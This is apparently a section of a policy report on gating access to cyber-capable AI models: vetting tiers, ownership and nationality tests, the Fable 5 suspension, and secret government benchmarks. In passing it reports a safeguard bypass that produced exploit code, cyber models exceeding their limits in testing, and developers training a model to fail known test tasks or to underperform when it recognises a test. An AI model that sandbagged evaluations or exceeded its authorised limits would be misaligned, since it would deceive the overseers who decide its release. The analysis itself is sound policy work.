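When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, individuals could qualify by passing an automated identity check, while researchers who needed more permissive models could only express interest in an invitation-only scheme. In April, OpenAI added tiers for users willing to do more to show that they were defenders. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with additional training for security work. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

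In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work with general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models for authorised attacks and vulnerability research.

OpenAI also measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, its main general-purpose model at the time, completed 1.5% of them for the public and 2.0% for members of Daybreak Blue, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

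These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted responses to requests and Anthropic counted completed operations. Both companies still reserve the large increase in capability for the tier that requires stronger evidence. OpenAI's test also understates Daybreak Blue's capability. Justicz found the Ubuntu flaw through that tier, and he told TechCrunch he had joined by uploading a photo of his driver's licence.

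OpenAI has since made it harder for individuals to qualify. They must now be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to comply. A security key makes an account much harder to steal but adds little evidence about the account owner's intentions.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cyber capability, members of either tier got fewer refusals on its best general-purpose model. Members now need Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals on Astra.

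| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI responded to greater danger mostly by giving the people it had already admitted less access, which took much less work than re-examining them all. It has said it is working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Daybreak Blue.

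GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI released in November, has the tightest rules. By default, requests from customers' programs must come from approved networks, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Members of Daybreak Red need separate approval to use the model, although OpenAI plans to give all of them access.

### How the two programmes differ

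Anthropic gives target review times for its two lower tiers. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak gives none and says only that approval is not automatic.

Anthropic also gives applicants details of the evidence it accepts for Red Team Access. OpenAI asks about an organisation's security capabilities and planned work, and may request further "verification or trust information". It also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which is again a judgement about benefit.

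A detailed list helps honest applicants prepare and understand why they failed. It also shows dishonest applicants what they need, as the published formula did in Colombia. That risk is smaller here because many of the items are entries in public records that other organisations control. A vague standard is harder to game, but it leaves more to the reviewer's discretion, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company applies it consistently.

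Both companies admit individuals to the lower tier after an identity check and do not let them apply for anything higher, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. OpenAI also requires the hardware key. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their security work, and Help Net Security reported that Anthropic was looking for researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities.

### Do the programmes favour established companies?

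The early participants were mostly large. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 organisations that had joined by mid-April, eight of which are banks or investment companies. Five of the 17, including Cisco and CrowdStrike, were also launch partners in Glasswing. Big companies are easy to verify and protect many people, so a gatekeeper that wanted to limit both mistakes would naturally start with them. But this meant that the organisations with the largest security teams also got the best tools first.

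Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. According to Axios, selective access also lets the companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. OpenAI states that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access. It gave some of its first cybersecurity grants to specialist security firms, such as Trail of Bits.

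The rules for independent researchers are easier to criticise. The self-employed penetration tester from the first example can get Defense Access as an individual, but this tier does not cover penetration testing. Registering a company and waiting a year would not be enough, because small firms need two certified testers. If her company had a recent CVE credit in its own name, she could qualify without a second tester. She would then need separate approval for each service she offered to clients. OpenAI would admit her to Daybreak Blue at most, unless she applied through an eligible business.

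Anthropic and OpenAI treat an organisation as a better guarantee against misuse than an individual, presumably because it has a reputation to lose and can supervise its staff. That may be true on average, but their programmes wrongly refuse some honest, skilled freelancers, just as the ACCESS supercomputer programme wrongly refuses some retired professors.

Anthropic partly addresses these problems in three ways. The individual tier gives freelancers some access quickly. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits, which reduces the harm from a slow review. Anyone who is turned down can apply again after seven days.

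Whether reapplying helps depends on why the company refused the applicant. The cheap test in the worked example rejects 10% of honest applicants and 80% of malicious ones. If the results of repeat applications were independent, only 1% of honest applicants would fail twice in a row, but a malicious applicant who tried four times would have a 59% chance of getting in. In practice, the same evidence will usually lead to the same decision, and Anthropic can compare a new application with the old one. It recommends reapplying mainly when an applicant's circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence.

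Some researchers object to the limits themselves, because attackers can use downloadable models with the safeguards removed while defenders wait for approval. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports this complaint about Daybreak Blue, and Justicz thought OpenAI had recently made that tier worse at finding vulnerabilities. The objection gets stronger as other models catch up, because H includes only the harm an attacker could not do without the restricted model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. Until then, admitting defenders first gives them time to fix flaws.

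### Access through security products

The companies also decide which security firms may build products on their restricted models. Anthropic argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because it lets a malicious user steer the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) proposed giving more people only the model's results, such as a patch or a security alert. A hospital could use a partner's tool that runs Mythos in the background, but could not ask the model for an exploit.

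This reduces the need to judge every user. Someone who can receive only patches for their own code can do much less harm, so a light check may be enough. Deciding which vendors to trust is harder, and it has commercial consequences. If two firms sell similar scanners and Anthropic approves only one, customers have a good reason to choose that one. Anthropic also sells a scanner, Claude Security, so it competes with some of the firms whose applications it judges.

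Anthropic has opened this route in stages. In October it accepted applications only for managed services, in which a security firm's staff operate the model and give the customer a finished report. By December it also accepted defensive products, but only if their users could not direct the model or see its raw output. Under a similar OpenAI scheme, approved partners can use its cyber models in products, managed services and work for clients, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

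### Correcting a wrong admission afterwards

Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data, so that it can see what they do with the model as well as what their application documents show about their past. Automated systems flag possible misuse, people review the flags, and the company can then narrow or withdraw access. A single request to exploit a flaw may be ambiguous, but a series of requests directed at systems the member has no connection with is much less so.

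If an attacker does $10,000 of harm a day and monitoring has a 10% chance of catching him each day, he lasts ten days on average and does about $100,000 of harm, compared with $3.65 million over a year without monitoring. Monitoring therefore lowers H in the expected-loss formula, so the company can use a less demanding entry test.

Monitoring is also error-prone, because honest penetration testers behave much like attackers. In the worked example, four of the 886 people who pass the cheap test are malicious. If monitoring flags 90% of the malicious members and 1% of the honest ones, it will flag three or four attackers and about nine honest people. Cutting off everyone flagged would therefore mostly punish honest members, which is why human review matters. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support such a review, and Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers with an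 exemption from data retention.

OpenAI has used automated monitoring for suspicious cyber activity since the February pilot. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has permission to do, which also guard against the model itself exceeding its limits. When OpenAI tested its models without their usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to IBTimes Australia. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

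As with rented computing, withdrawing access works best against long jobs. It does nothing about an exploit the model has already written, and Justicz needed only two hours to find a severe flaw. If most of the harm comes from the first day's work, monitoring that takes ten days to detect misuse will prevent little of it, so the entry test has to exclude more of the people who would misuse the model.

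Anthropic can also correct fewer mistakes where it keeps no data, because it has less evidence to show when it has misjudged an organisation. Organisations already exempt from data retention for its most capable models can keep that exemption for internal use when they join. They may well be trustworthy customers with strict confidentiality rules. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control while keeping safeguards against misuse, but this option was not yet generally available in early December.

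## Nationality, ownership and location as grounds for refusal

Certificates and credited vulnerabilities help only applicants from countries that the AI company serves. A security researcher in Shanghai, for example, can't use Claude however good her record is. Anthropic does not sell to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, among other places, according to RTÉ, and OpenAI does not offer its products in China either.

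Origin is the easiest proxy to check because the gatekeeper often knows it before asking a question, reading a test report or telephoning a client. A website's operator can tell roughly where a request comes from, a payment card has a billing country, and a company's registration lists its home country.

"Origin" covers location, nationality and ownership, and an applicant may qualify on some of these but not others. A Canadian engineer might work in San Francisco for a Chinese-owned firm. She is in a supported country and has a passport from a US ally, but Anthropic would refuse her employer access because of its ownership.

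### What origin stands for

Gatekeepers mostly use origin to judge an applicant's exposure to a hostile government. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that companies under Chinese control can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they would find these demands hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff want. On this argument, origin is a better proxy for exposure than for intent, since an honest company can receive the same order as a dishonest one.

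Location can also be a proxy for whether a company can enforce a contract. An American company can realistically sue a customer in Toronto who breaks the terms of service. It has little hope of doing so against a customer in Pyongyang, so it has more reason to be careful before giving that customer access.

Neither reason helps to tell apart two applicants from the same country, a weakness that the country tiers for chips shared.

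### Anthropic's ownership rule

A company can easily satisfy a rule based only on location by using a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic found that companies from restricted regions were still using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to those subsidiaries. It now refuses any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a restricted region, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among those affected, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder.

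Anthropic's rule combines a numerical ownership threshold with a broader standard of "control". The threshold is quick to apply, but it counts only ownership by companies, so it leaves out a Singapore firm owned directly by a businessman in Beijing. The control standard could cover that firm, and also one in which a Chinese shareholder owns 40% and chooses the board. However, applicants can't predict the result as easily under this standard, and Anthropic has to investigate more.

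Ownership rules also produce false refusals. If a Chinese food group bought 60% of a Norwegian fish farm, the farm would lose access to Claude even if it kept the same managers, staff and computers.

### The Commerce Department's 50% rule

The US Commerce Department has a similar rule for exports, but it starts from named companies rather than countries. The department keeps lists of foreign organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence, the best known of which is the Entity List. In the past, the restrictions did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary unless it was listed itself.

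In September 2025, the department's export bureau, BIS, published the Affiliates Rule to close this gap. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations own 50% or more. Chinese shareholders that are not listed do not count towards the 50%. American companies are exempt even if a listed organisation owns most of them, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

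BIS leaves most of the checking of customers' ownership to the exporter. An exporter that knows a listed organisation owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence. A customer with secretive shareholders may therefore miss out on a purchase even if it is below the ownership threshold.

The rule had been in force for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals (Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026)). BIS has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 but has not repealed or changed the rule, so the restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again (Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026)). BIS suspended the rule as a trade concession, not because the listed companies and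 their subsidiaries had become safer.

### Adding stakes or multiplying them

An ownership percentage depends on how the gatekeeper calculates it. Suppose a robotics firm in Singapore applies to buy American chips. A listed Chinese company owns 25% of the firm directly, and it also owns 60% of a holding company that owns another 25% of the firm. Unconnected investors own the remaining half.

| Method of counting | Listed company's stake | Under a test of "50% or more" | Under a test of "more than 50%" |
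|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stake only | 25% | Passes | Passes |
| Multiply through each layer, then add | 25% + (60% × 25%) = 40% | Passes | Passes |
| Count the holding company's stake in full, then add | 25% + 25% = 50% | Restricted | Passes |

BIS uses the last method. The listed company owns at least half of the holding company, so the holding company is itself restricted and its whole 25% counts. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) confirms that the test includes unlisted owners that are restricted only because of who owns them.

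Anthropic has not stated whether it adds stakes or multiplies them. The firm passes Anthropic's numerical test either way, because 50% is not "more than 50%". If the holding company bought one more percentage point, the firm would be refused by adding (51%) but would pass by multiplying (40.6%).

If a listed company owns 51% of a second company, which owns 51% of a third, which owns 51% of a fourth, BIS restricts the fourth company even though the listed company's share of its profits is only 13.3% (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). If the listed company instead owns 49% of a holding company that owns all of another firm, that firm is unrestricted, although the listed company's share of its profits is 49%.

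Counting majorities in full is still the better method if the gatekeeper is worried about control. An owner with a majority at every level can usually appoint the directors of each company in the chain, and could pass on a government's order. A share of the profits matters much less for control. The method can miss owners just below the threshold, since an owner with 49% can often outvote many small shareholders, and the BIS rule does not automatically cover control without ownership.

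An owner with 51% also has a reason to sell two percentage points, which might barely reduce its influence. Nvidia gave up much more when it cut the H20's arithmetic speed to meet the chip limits. If the Affiliates Rule returns, more owners may hold stakes just below 50%.

### Copying through fraudulent accounts

Tests of origin also fail when applicants lie. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly trained their own models on its answers to copy its abilities, a method known as distillation. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

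That averages roughly 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The pattern became clear when Anthropic looked at many accounts together. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts.

Other evidence pointed to particular companies. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

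All of this comes from Anthropic, which did not publish the records an outsider would need to test its conclusions. The closest thing to an independent check is its report that other companies had seen some of the same users on their platforms. Anthropic also competes with the three developers and used the findings to argue for strict limits on chip exports. Its claims about who ran the accounts are therefore best treated as allegations. Fortune (2026) also noted that the line between such copying and standard industry practice is blurred, since developers routinely distil their own models.

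If Anthropic is right, the 24,000 accounts are one of the few published counts of false admissions to an AI model. The count is a minimum because it includes only the accounts Anthropic found. An error rate can't be calculated from it, because Anthropic did not report how many applicants from unsupported regions it turned away.

A company checks location at sign-up, but it can detect copying only from what the customer does afterwards. Behaviour is also closer than location to what Anthropic wants to prevent. A location check would let in a developer in a supported country who went on to copy Claude in the same way, but monitoring could catch them.

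The disadvantage is delay. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but Anthropic could not take back the answers it had already given. Anthropic has since built systems to recognise such patterns and coordinated accounts, and it shares technical signs of copying with other AI companies and cloud providers. Seferis and Fist propose a similar way to detect divided training runs.

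### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government applied a nationality test for access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to selected partners.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign-national employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg News.

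US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. Foreign persons include engineers on temporary work visas but not permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum.

The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The government could easily prescribe a nationality test, but Anthropic had never collected the information needed to apply one.

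Lutnick did not explain the reason in detail. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. If those tests are sound, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models.

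On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, including earlier government access to new models. It had also trained a new safety filter, which it reported would block the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but would also block more harmless coding requests. Foreign users regained access to the model, but all users had more harmless requests refused.

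### How little foreignness reveals

Nobody has published the number of people who lost access by nationality, but a hypothetical example shows why a ban on foreigners refuses so many honest users. Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom 10,000 are dangerous. If foreigners make up 70% of all users and 90% of the dangerous ones, banning them excludes 70 million people, of whom 9,000 are dangerous. If nationals of a few hostile countries make up 1% of all users and half of the dangerous ones, banning only those nationals excludes 1 million people, of whom 5,000 are dangerous.

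| Who loses access | Dangerous users excluded | Honest users excluded | Honest users excluded per dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | about 10,000 |
| All foreign persons | 9,000 | 69,991,000 | about 7,800 |
| Nationals of a few hostile countries | 5,000 | 995,000 | about 200 |

The ban on all foreigners is hardly more selective than switching the model off for everyone, because most people in the world are foreigners. The narrower rule is far more selective, but it misses half of the dangerous users.

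The directive required a licence for every foreign person in the world, but the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the regulation this broadly. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never receives the model, so it is doubtful that access counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), however, considers the government's authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

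The sudden removal of the models also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The directive made no exception even for the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that the order would have affected far fewer people if Anthropic had asked users for their nationality. But users could lie on a form, and document checks make mistakes. The best system that Fatima and colleagues tested had a false-refusal rate of 10.5%, which would shut out more than three million of the 30 million US persons in the example above. Anthropic would also have to store identity records on every applicant.

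Even perfect records would not show who uses the model. R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the directive, notes that it did not stop an American from forwarding the answers to a foreigner. Businesses that build Claude into their own software would also have to work out which employees could reach it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace every internal tool that might send a request to the models.

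### Employment law and foreign researchers

A test of nationality also creates legal problems for employers. US law generally forbids them to hire, fire or recruit on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin. The U.S. Department of Justice warns in *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) that export rules contain no hiring requirements and so don't justify reserving a job for citizens. An AI company that lacks an export licence may have to keep an employee away from a model, but it generally can't avoid the problem by recruiting only Americans.

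The way an employer checks citizenship can itself break the law. The department advises employers to ask about citizenship only where a job involves controlled items, and to keep the answers separate from the ordinary check on permission to work. General Motors combined the two checks and, under a settlement with the department, had to separate them and stop requiring permanent residents to show foreign passports, according to National Law Review. These rules protect workers and don't determine whether a company may refuse a customer because of nationality.

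A deemed-export rule would affect many people at AI companies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them are citizens or permanent residents, so the rule would affect a smaller share, but it would still exclude some of the people who build and test the models' safeguards.

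The article proposes a more accurate test than nationality alone, one that American arms-export rules already allow in certain cases. The employer looks for "substantive contacts" with a country of concern, such as regular travel there, continuing business ties or contact with its agents. For most employees, the employer would check only their status and whether they appear on the government's lists. It would also review the contacts of those who run cyber or weapons evaluations, and it would investigate the few who could copy the model itself most thoroughly.

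This two-stage test concentrates the expensive work where a wrong admission would do the most harm. It is slower than checking passports, and employees may find it more intrusive. Under California law, an employer that has an outside firm investigate an employee must disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the employee request a copy of the report, which could alert a spy to the investigation. The article suggests that the federal government could do the sensitive part and give the company only a recommendation.

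### The case for a blunt rule

Supporters of blunt rules argue that a better test is useless if it comes too late. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case persuasive. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The lack of review is why the directive could take effect within three days of the models' release.

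The expected-loss formula supports this argument more strongly for a short suspension than for a long one. If losing the model costs each of 100 million users ten cents a day, the suspension costs $10 million a day, or $180 million over 18 days. If officials see a 10% chance that the bypass is as serious as they fear, a two-day suspension is worthwhile if it would prevent at least $200 million of harm in that case, but an 18-day suspension would have to prevent at least $1.8 billion.

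Comparing the Amazon results with what other models could do probably required only days of work. Anthropic objected on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws. Because Anthropic was an interested party, officials were right not to accept this claim untested, but it was an obvious claim to test.

A blunt rule can also be predictable, which matters a good deal to honest applicants. Two officials who add up the same ownership stakes will reach the same answer, and a company can calculate the total before it applies. The Fable 5 directive was not predictable, since Anthropic learned of it on the day it took effect. The Affiliates Rule is more predictable on paper, but BIS published the latest extension of the rule's suspension on 9 November 2026, the last day of the earlier suspension. In late October, Dechert was still telling exporters to get their ownership checks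 ready for the following month.

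## The US government's list of trusted partners

The Fable 5 suspension excluded people by nationality. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier, on 2 June 2026, the government instead helps choose the organisations that get a powerful model first. The order contains one test for models and another for the organisations that want them early. The government keeps the model test secret and has apparently never published criteria for the organisations.

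### The order's two tests

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide what score makes a model a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides whether a particular model qualifies.

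A benchmark score is a closer proxy for danger than training compute, the public alternative, but the government can't get a score until there is a model to test.

The second test selects *trusted partners*, organisations that receive a covered model before everyone else. The government and the developer choose them together to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Both aims are about the good a partner could do with the model. The order sets conditions on confidentiality and insider risk for the government's own access, but none for the partners.

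A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If the government has the model for the full 30 days and partners then have it for three weeks, the public gets it 51 days after the government did.

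Participation is voluntary. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. That statement doesn't limit powers under other laws, such as the export law the Commerce Department used for the Fable 5 directive. The order also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a hospital left off a partner list could not use the order to challenge the decision in court.

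### The limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, before the agencies had finished designing the voluntary framework. Two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

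OpenAI confirmed the request when it announced the model on 26 June. It described the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could simply mean that officials saw the list. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government was approving access customer by customer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that roughly 20 customers were approved and that OpenAI had not named them. The evidence that the government could reject a customer therefore comes from news reports, not from OpenAI's statement.

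OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, and by August it was offering Sol to the public. It was also working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases", according to Fortune (2026).

The trusted partners that regained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the day of Sol's launch were all big US companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order had said that agencies should help organisations get such tools, and its examples included much smaller ones, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

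### The July report on partner lists

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order called for. Its announced purpose was to pool and rank software flaws and coordinate their repair (Stanciuc, 2026, *Gold Eagle*). The order gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing who gets a model.

Two days later, CNBC reported that it would have one. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story, relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. One said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of which companies could use new models. Future releases would need explicit government approval of the partners, taking the decision away from Anthropic and OpenAI.

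A White House official, also unnamed, told CNBC that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be partly true. A company may be legally free to ignore a request but comply anyway, because the government has just shown it can shut off a model by other means. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists other sources of leverage, including government contracts and research funding.

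Anthropic and OpenAI were still setting the entry requirements for their own programmes in the autumn, so the companies kept some control of admissions. Anthropic's joint reviews with the government support part of the CNBC report, but only for one tier at one company.

### A framework completed but not published

The White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline at the start of August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments, according to Politico, as cited by Campus Technology. They asked to keep running comparison tests during development without government interference, and the White House reportedly agreed. The largest developers therefore knew much more about the rules than a start-up that would have to follow them.

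*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open models, which anyone can download. Nobody can limit an open model to trusted partners once it is released, but a government could still test it beforehand. A dangerous open model would be a permanent false admission, because nobody can recall the copies.

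Five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August to explain how it would classify models, which agencies would decide and how developers could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review.

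In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies wanting early access were also confused about how to qualify for the trusted partner programme. It described membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

### The UK institute's loss of early access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had examined earlier Anthropic models before their release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to Parliament in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, says Anthropic explained that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

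The evidence about later models is weaker. Politico's unnamed sources said the White House's cyber office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official, also unnamed, told Politico this was the policy for every new frontier model. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which fits a policy of American testing first but not a complete ban on foreign testers.

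Excluding AISI looks like a false refusal if the aim is to find a model's flaws before criminals do, because AISI has the skill and has tested earlier models. But the refusal is deliberate if officials want to keep the most capable models in American hands for a few more weeks. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) supports the second explanation. It reports that the administration now judges allies by how they help the United States win the AI race. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell which aim officials are pursuing.

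### What changed between October and December

Most of the changes since September concern other parts of AI policy. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said the task force is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

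In November the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who put the June order into effect, with Kirsten Davies, previously the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross was still warning against overregulation on 1 October, as Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director*. Davies has run cybersecurity for large companies, whereas senators had questioned Cairncross's lack of experience in the field.

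On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announced dates don't include one for publishing the framework or the criteria for partners.

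### Secrecy as a defence against gaming the model test

The usual argument for a classified benchmark is that a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. Here the developer would probably want a low score, because covered status can delay a release and restrict sales. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and covers any model that completes at least half. A model that can complete 120 scores 60%. If the developer knows 50 of the tasks and trains the model to fail them, the model loses about 30 successes and scores about 45%. It is now below the threshold but almost as good at attacking real software.

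If the tasks are secret, the developer has to weaken the model's cyber skills more generally to get the same result. That makes the model less dangerous, which is what the government wants. Another reason for secrecy, according to Campus Technology, is that detailed tests of cyberattack skills could help malicious developers improve their own systems.

The protection is incomplete. A developer could train a model to perform badly whenever it recognises a test. If the government runs the benchmark on the developer's servers, the developer may also be able to read the tasks in its records. The agencies can reduce these risks by running the model on their own machines and replacing old tasks.

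The simplest way to avoid the test is not to submit a model, and secrecy doesn't prevent that. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The exemption for open models leaves another gap. Developers would rarely give away an expensive model just to avoid a 30-day review, but some, such as China's Moonshot AI, release open models for other reasons.

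Secrecy also harms honest developers and their customers. A hospital that buys a reviewed model doesn't know which tests the government ran or what counted as passing. Developers are slightly better off, because the order lets them ask whether a model under development is covered. But they can't easily dispute the answer, and the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it.

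Most of these problems arise because the government keeps more than the tasks secret. It could withhold the tasks but name the skills it tests, publish the threshold and report how consistently the benchmark ranks older models. A developer that knew all this would still have to change the model's general abilities to change its score.

### Secrecy as a defence against gaming the partner test

Secret criteria for partners are harder to defend. The order focuses mainly on critical infrastructure, and a criminal can't readily acquire a power station or a hospital to qualify. Hardt and colleagues' model implies that publishing a rule does little harm when applicants can't easily change the features it uses.

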